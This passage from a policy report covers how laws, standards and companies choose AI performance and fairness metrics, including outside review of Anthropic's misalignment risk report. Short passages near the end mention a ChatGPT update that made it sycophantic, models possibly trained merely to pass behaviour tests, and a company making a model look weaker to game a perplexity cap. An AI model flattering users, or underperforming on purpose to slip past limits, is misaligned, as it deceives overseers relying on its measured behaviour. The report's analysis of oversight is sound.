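These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

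The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to specify how developers can comply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a developer that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The European Commission had proposed that the duties apply only once the standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU's governments and Parliament insisted on fixed dates instead, so the duties could still take effect before the standards are ready. Systems already in use by then generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly.

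One amendment makes bias easier to measure. An organisation cannot compare groups if it doesn't know who belongs to them, a problem that limited DWP's analysis to age. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new law extends the legal basis for this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

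#### Organisations that build on a language model

Under Article 25, a company takes on the developer's duties if it changes the purpose of someone else's general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs could therefore become responsible for choosing, testing and documenting the metrics, even though it did not train the model and cannot see inside it.

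The EU AI Act treats safety separately, in Article 55. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find serious risks. These evaluations are meant to find failures to prevent harm, such as a model complying with a harmful request. The article doesn't require developers to also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

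### Voluntary standards

Organisations that want more guidance can turn to standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It advises organisations to:

- choose metrics for their most significant risks first
- record any risks that they will not or cannot measure
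- test performance in conditions similar to those of actual use
- evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

The second item is unusual, and it is useful because a team that launched a chatbot without a sycophancy test would have to record that it had none, making the gap harder to overlook. But the framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

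The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards for AI. Their standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), requires an organisation that adopts it to decide what to measure, how and when, and to keep evidence of the results. Companies can be certified against it, but the certificate shows only that a company has a process for measuring its systems, not that the systems are accurate or fair. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers how to assess classification performance. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), on bias, describes several fairness measures, including equalised odds and equal selection rates, but does not specify which to use.

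Voluntary standards can gain legal force indirectly. Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. This defence rewards companies for following a process, regardless of their measured results.

### The US credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age and other characteristics. From 1977 Regulation B, which implements the Act, also recognised disparate impact (the "effects test"), so a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. The regulation did not prescribe a metric, but a lender could hardly assess its legal risk without comparing outcomes across groups and looking for less discriminatory alternatives.

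The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule on 22 April 2026 that removed the test from 21 July. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion breaks the rules only if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

#### The dispute over the wording

The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the credit law. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws with phrases that refer to the effects of an action, and the credit law contains no such phrase. The main employment law, by contrast, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the housing law covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home.

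Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and to a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, which applied disparate impact to a section of the housing law that, like the credit law, has no wording about effects. The CFPB replies that the housing law also contains an exemption that would be pointless unless disparate-impact claims were possible, and that the credit law has no equivalent. This is a serious legal argument, and it could be right even if the test was good policy.

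Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some commenters objected that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that deliberate proxies remain illegal and that the effects test could burden AI developers and so hold back models that expand access to credit. But a model trained to predict defaults can pick up a proxy for race without anyone intending it, which a ban on deliberate proxies doesn't cover.

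The CFPB was also concerned that the test pushed lenders to consider race when designing their policies, to avoid unequal results. Critics replied that the proposal gave no example of this happening. The concern has some basis, since a lender that picks the fairer of two equally accurate models does so because of its effects on different groups. But the lender then applies the same model to every applicant, which is very different from setting separate standards by race.

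#### The accuracy test that remains

Regulation B still requires a credit scoring system that uses age to be statistically sound, and the lender must keep checking that the system predicts risk. One method the regulation suggests is to compare default rates across score ranges, which can serve as a check on calibration.

A score can pass that check overall and still overstate the risk for one group and understate it for another, as with the benefits office's scores for cleared claims in the first section. An organisation would have to compare the groups to find this.

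Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep making such comparisons, which often require estimating applicants' race from other information because the rules generally stop lenders from asking. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Cautious lenders are therefore unsure whether measuring a disparity will protect them or create evidence against them.

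#### Court challenges

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes the first, which two non-profits and two companies filed in Washington in May. One of the companies, BLDS, provides statistical analysis to lenders, so it has both relevant expertise and a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and thinks the conservative majority there may well side with the CFPB.

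The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The new version of Regulation B applies unless a court rules otherwise.

### What other US laws still require

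The CFPB's rule changes only credit law. Disparate-impact claims remain possible under federal employment law and federal housing law, which covers mortgages. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep doing disparate-impact analysis because of these laws and because many states also recognise such claims. The largest gap is in loans unrelated to housing, such as credit cards, car loans and most of the personal loans that Upstart handles. For those, a lender's duty to avoid unintended disparities now depends largely on state law.

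Federal enforcement has weakened even where the statutes are unchanged. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the rule follows an April 2025 presidential order telling agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law permits. Workers and borrowers can still sue, but they usually lack the data that a regulator could demand.

States are taking different approaches. Under California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested an automated system for bias, and how well, is relevant to a discrimination claim. The regulations do not require such testing, so employers have a reason to measure bias and some freedom over how they do it. Under Texas's AI law, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove an intention to discriminate.

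Colorado nearly adopted an approach like the EU's. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required deployers of high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments that included a description of the metrics they used to evaluate performance. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, the state replaced the Act. The new law drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

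The remaining duties are to document automated systems, disclose their use and respect certain consumer rights when the systems materially influence important decisions. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The state's attorney general has until the same date to adopt rules on what companies must disclose (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). A consumer may therefore learn that a system influenced a decision even though no one has measured whether the system treats groups differently.

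### Federal purchasing rules

The US government also influences metrics as a customer. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies to apply the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality when they buy large language models. Government Executive (2025) reports that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies and must also make existing contracts comply. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies the principles to its own purchases.

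The principles describe qualities that a model should have, so someone still has to turn them into measurements. Truth-seeking is the easier of the two to measure, because it includes a duty to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", which tests such as RefusalBench already measure.

Neutrality is harder to measure. An agency could ask a model to write 100 letters supporting various policies and 100 opposing them, then compare how often it refuses. If it refused 2 of the first set and 12 of the second, the gap would be worth investigating. But when one side relies on a false claim, a truthful model should treat the two requests differently, so equal treatment is a poor target. Neutrality and truthfulness can therefore conflict, and a supplier that reports results for only one of them could look better than it should.

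More companies may soon face such questions. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, consulted on a standard contract clause for AI. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the draft covers AI contractors use in their work as well as AI they supply to the government.

### Fixed metric or free choice

Prescribing a metric stops organisations from choosing one after they see the results. It also lets anyone check the arithmetic and compare employers. But a formula written for one kind of tool can miss the harm done by another, as the median rule does when only the top scorers get interviews. Developers can also meet the target without fixing the problem. There is also no obvious formula for assessing a chatbot's advice about childcare costs.

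Letting organisations choose their own metrics avoids those problems, because a hospital can measure missed diagnoses and a benefits office can measure wrongful investigations. But the organisation choosing the metric also has the most to gain from a flattering one. The duty to justify the choice helps only if someone with the necessary expertise and no stake in the product reads the justification.

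Requiring no measurement costs the least and spares organisations from optimising for a badly designed metric. Some will measure anyway, by choice or because another law gives them reason to. Those that don't will have no figures to publish or defend in court, which puts more conscientious competitors at a disadvantage.

A law could require organisations to publish counts instead of a ratio, which would give much of the benefit of both a fixed metric and a free choice. For a hiring tool, the employer would publish how many people in each group applied and how many passed the cut-off it used. For a fraud model, the agency would publish the four cells of the table in the first section for each group, as far as it knew them. Readers could then calculate whichever measure they thought mattered, just as they can work out the base rates from Amsterdam's published rates. The organisation could still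 choose which measure to improve, but it couldn't hide the others.

Even then, accuracy would remain uncertain because employers rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed, and people in very small groups would need protection from being identified. Local Law 144 also shows that a duty to publish achieves little if the regulator doesn't know who is using the tools. A public register would help. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, which regulators and researchers could at least use to identify systems to examine.

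## Who chooses the metrics inside an organisation

Most laws and standards that require measurement leave the choice of metric to the organisation. Studies of the people who build AI products suggest that engineers do much of the choosing, and that time, data and the cost of experts limit what they can measure.

### What teams measure

The fullest recent evidence is about agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, often using tools such as databases. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. It focuses on the 86 survey responses about systems already in use or on trial. Respondents could skip questions, so many of the figures are based on far fewer answers.

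Of 66 respondents, 80% built their agent to raise productivity and only 12% to reduce risk. Interviewed teams commonly measured productivity by comparing how long a task took with and without the agent. A team can time a task immediately, but showing that an agent has reduced a risk takes much longer.

Teams relied mainly on people to judge whether the outputs were correct. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% had experts, operators or users check the outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could choose more than one). With so few respondents, the true share relying on people could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 90%.

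Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and used A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. One team used no automated checks and adjusted its agent for each client based on that client's feedback.

Pan and colleagues found practical reasons for this. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to test on, and some spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that built voice agents gave each client different tools and local dialogue, so no single test suited them all. An AI insurance agent's mistakes became apparent only later, through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Programming was an exception, because a team can run the code and see whether it works.

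Price had limited influence on which model teams chose. Teams said that even the most powerful models cost little to run compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose work the agents supported. But these experts also have to write and mark the tests, so their time limits how much a team can measure.

Some teams saved experts' time by having a model judge score its confidence in each answer. Experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest, because the judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Suppose the judge passes 900 answers a day and experts recheck 45 of them. If 2% of the passed answers are wrong, the experts will find about one mistake a day and need about 20 working days to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point.

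Fairness ranked low among these teams' concerns. Of 29 respondents, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, as their greatest challenge, and only one chose transparency and governance, the category that includes bias. Pan and colleagues warn that a low rank does not mean a problem is solved or unimportant. About half of the systems served the organisation's own employees, who can often catch an error before it does much harm. A benefits office whose chatbot answers the public has less reason to give fairness a low priority.

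The researchers found their first interviewees through their own professional networks, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They studied systems that had reached users, so they learned less about projects that failed. They present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as firm estimates of how common each practice is.

### Who decides, and whose priorities count

The engineers whom Pan and colleagues interviewed chose models by trying the most powerful ones available and comparing the results on their own task. Experts helped write test questions, and some clients shaped the product through their feedback. The interviews contain less about the managers who approve a release.

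Older research on fairness shows the pressures on that choice more clearly. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at ten large companies and surveyed another 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Many teams lacked the demographic data they needed to compare groups. Some learned of serious problems from customers' complaints. Practitioners also wanted help collecting better data, while academic researchers had concentrated on correcting models.

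Madaio, Egede and colleagues studied the choice of metric more directly in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), through interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams were planning to compare their systems' performance across demographic groups, but struggled to choose performance metrics, decide which groups to compare and find suitable data. They had little contact with the people their systems affected, and business pressures led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. Both studies predate most products built on language models, but a team using a language model faces the same decisions about groups and data.

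Practitioners' priorities also differ from the public's. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues surveyed 607 Americans and 140 AI practitioners for a 2022 paper, and Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) compared the respondents' answers with those of language models in *Are We Aligned?*. When asked to pick the five most important of 12 values, the public and the practitioners both chose privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, but the practitioners' fifth value was fairness, while the public's was performance.

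If an organisation consulted the public, people might therefore tell it to put more weight on accuracy. But the survey covered values in general, and someone wrongly flagged by a fraud model may answer differently from the average American.

A team that asks a language model what the public wants may get the opinion of its own profession instead. The eight most consistent models that Yamani and colleagues tested all picked the same five values as the practitioners. Their rankings of the 12 values correlated at 0.69 to 0.88 with the practitioners' ranking, but only 0.37 to 0.53 with the public's. When the models then ranked features for a piece of software, their rankings did not consistently match the values they had just picked.

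### Controls on the choice

An organisation can limit how freely a product team picks its metrics. The arguments for most of these limits are based on reasoning and individual failures. There is little evidence from comparing similar organisations with and without each limit, which would be a proper test.

#### Thresholds fixed in advance

A team that fixes its metrics and thresholds before seeing any results cannot choose the most favourable ones afterwards. Suppose a change has no effect, and the team checks ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one will show an improvement is about 40%. If the team had named one metric in advance, the chance would be only 5%.

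Fixing a threshold in advance fails as a control if the team can easily move it or sets it so low that any version would pass. Some changes are justified, because a threshold set with too little information may turn out to be unreasonable. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between two of its safety reports, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists both revisions near the beginning. Publishing a change lets readers question it, but doesn't show that the new threshold is better. Fixing thresholds in advance is sound statistical practice, but its effect on how organisations choose AI metrics is untested.

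#### Written reasons for weights

If an organisation writes down its reasons for the weight it gives each metric, someone has to notice that the weight exists. Otherwise, a software default may set it. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to explain their choice of performance metrics, but any organisation can do this voluntarily.

Vague written reasons for a metric's weight are of little use. "Safety has a weight of 20% because it is important" would justify 50% equally well. "We would give up 15 correct answers to avoid one harmful one" is more useful, because a reader can disagree with the figure and check whether the final choice followed it. Cotra (2026) similarly complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly prove or disprove. It is untested whether written reasons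 improve decisions or only their documentation.

#### A reviewer outside the product team

A reviewer who doesn't answer to the product team can ask why a metric is missing without risking their deadline or bonus. American banks have the most developed version of this kind of independent review. In 2011 their regulators issued guidance, SR 11-7, on the models banks use to make loans, set prices and estimate losses. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

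SR 11-7 said that effective review of a model depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose pay depends on the launch has a reason to approve it. One who doesn't understand the model is likely to miss its faults, and one whom managers can ignore is unlikely to change anything. A benefits office could apply the same criteria when it asks an analyst from another department to review its chatbot. The analyst would need the raw results, including those for versions the team rejected, because otherwise the team could choose which results to show.

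On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* lists the core subjects as developing, validating, monitoring and inventorying models, and governing their use. Banks are to match their effort to the risk. According to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

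The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving," according to American Banker. It therefore covers a bank's ordinary model for predicting loan defaults but not its customer service chatbot. Protiviti, a consulting firm, reports that the regulators have promised to ask for information about AI models. Until they go further, a bank can use the guidance's structure for its chatbot but cannot cite the guidance as a standard the chatbot meets.

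Banks' long experience shows that large organisations can run independent reviews of thousands of models. It is weaker evidence that these reviews lead to better choices, and at least one review failed badly.

#### A log of metric changes

In January 2012, JPMorgan's investment office exceeded a limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. Later that month the bank adopted a new model, approved by its reviewers, that cut the office's figure by about half and ended the breach. The change made a dangerous portfolio look safer, and the office went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by a US Senate subcommittee. A team can redefine a chatbot's accuracy in the same way.

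Suppose the benefits office's chatbot gives complete, correct answers to 80% of questions and useful partial answers to another 8%. If the office starts counting partial answers as correct, accuracy rises from 80% to 88% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A log of the date, the old and new definitions, the reason for the change and who approved it would prevent anyone from mistaking this for progress. The log should also include the scores of at least one version of the chatbot under both definitions.

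Reviewers can also keep such a record of their own work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It published both reviews and explained in an appendix how they differed (METR, 2026).

Keeping a log does not ensure that anyone acts on it. People at JPMorgan knew the model had changed and the limit had been exceeded, but they let the trading continue. A log can also omit metrics that a team considered and dropped, which may be the most revealing ones. Keeping a log takes little effort, but there is no good evidence of how often it prevents a bad decision.

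#### A right to stop a release

A reviewer who can't stop a release can only advise. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI promised to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics looked good. In August 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the company delayed a model, citing a safety review. But a delay that managers agree to doesn't show that a reviewer could have imposed it on them.

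A company can also abandon its safety commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute over the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. An expert panel quoted by Forkast said that leading companies had weakened or voided earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving goalposts". Flexibility has some value, because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But the right to stop gives little protection in the cases that matter most if a company can cancel it once stopping becomes expensive.

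Reviewers will also stop some good releases. Suppose 5 releases in 100 are seriously flawed, and a reviewer stops 4 of those and 10% of the other 95. About 70% of the releases the reviewer stops will be good ones, and managers who notice this may begin to overrule the reviewer routinely. An organisation could make this less likely by letting the reviewer order further tests before a final refusal, and by requiring a named senior manager to give written reasons for any override. Both measures are plausible, but neither is supported by good evidence.

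#### A say for affected people

People harmed by a system's errors may weigh them differently from those who run it. In the earlier comparison of three systems for the benefits office, an official who thought that avoiding one harmful answer was worth 10 correct ones would choose system A, the most accurate. A claimant who put the figure at 20 would choose system C, the safest. These choices leave aside the impact ratio and any floors. The office has to decide whose figure to use, and it shouldn't hide the disagreement by taking an average.

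Comments from Amsterdam's Participation Council led the city to drop several variables from Smart Check, but the city went ahead with the pilot against the council's advice. Consultation can also fail because the organisation asks too late, picks people who are easy to reach or presents choices that only a statistician would understand. Metric elicitation would avoid the last problem by asking people to choose between concrete results. No one has tested whether giving affected people a vote on a system's metrics leads to fairer results.

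### Outside review of Anthropic's risk report

A reviewer employed by the company still depends on it for a salary. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show what an outside reviewer can add and how much that reviewer depends on the company for access.

One part of the report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Anthropic considers the models unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, expects little harm from their known faults, thinks severe unknown faults are very unlikely, and expects its safeguards to stop most of the remaining dangers. It also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, but that review was hardly independent because Claude was the product being assessed.

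Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. An argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as later models become more capable.

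That review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. According to Akinai (2026), a Japanese news article, Anthropic began in mid-October to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. METR published two further assessments on 5 November.

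| METR's assessment | What METR could see | What Anthropic removed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 20 October | The internal risk report | Nothing | Risk probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| Automated research, 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | METR describes any removals that affected its conclusions | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |
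| Speed of AI research, 5 November | Extensive internal data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before |

With more access, METR could question whether Anthropic had applied its own threshold correctly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration, so Anthropic still had a good deal to interpret even though the threshold was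 fixed in advance.

Readers outside METR could check less of the new evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed information that might help other developers speed up. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and publish a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

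The evidence for outside review is stronger than the evidence for most controls inside a company, because METR published disagreements that Anthropic had reason to avoid. But Anthropic agreed to these reviews voluntarily, as Upstart did with its monitor, and a company with more to hide could refuse. A deeper problem, according to Cotra, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to pass.

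### A dispute over a shared metric

Rival companies can expose the weaknesses of each other's metrics, as an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic showed in late 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies agree on limits to AI capabilities and pass each one only with adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company subject to a limit would gain by making its model look weaker than it is, for example by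 adjusting it to predict ordinary text badly while still doing its work well. Kaplan also warned that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its prediction of text. Both companies have a commercial interest in where the limits fall, but outsiders can judge Kaplan's objections on their merits.
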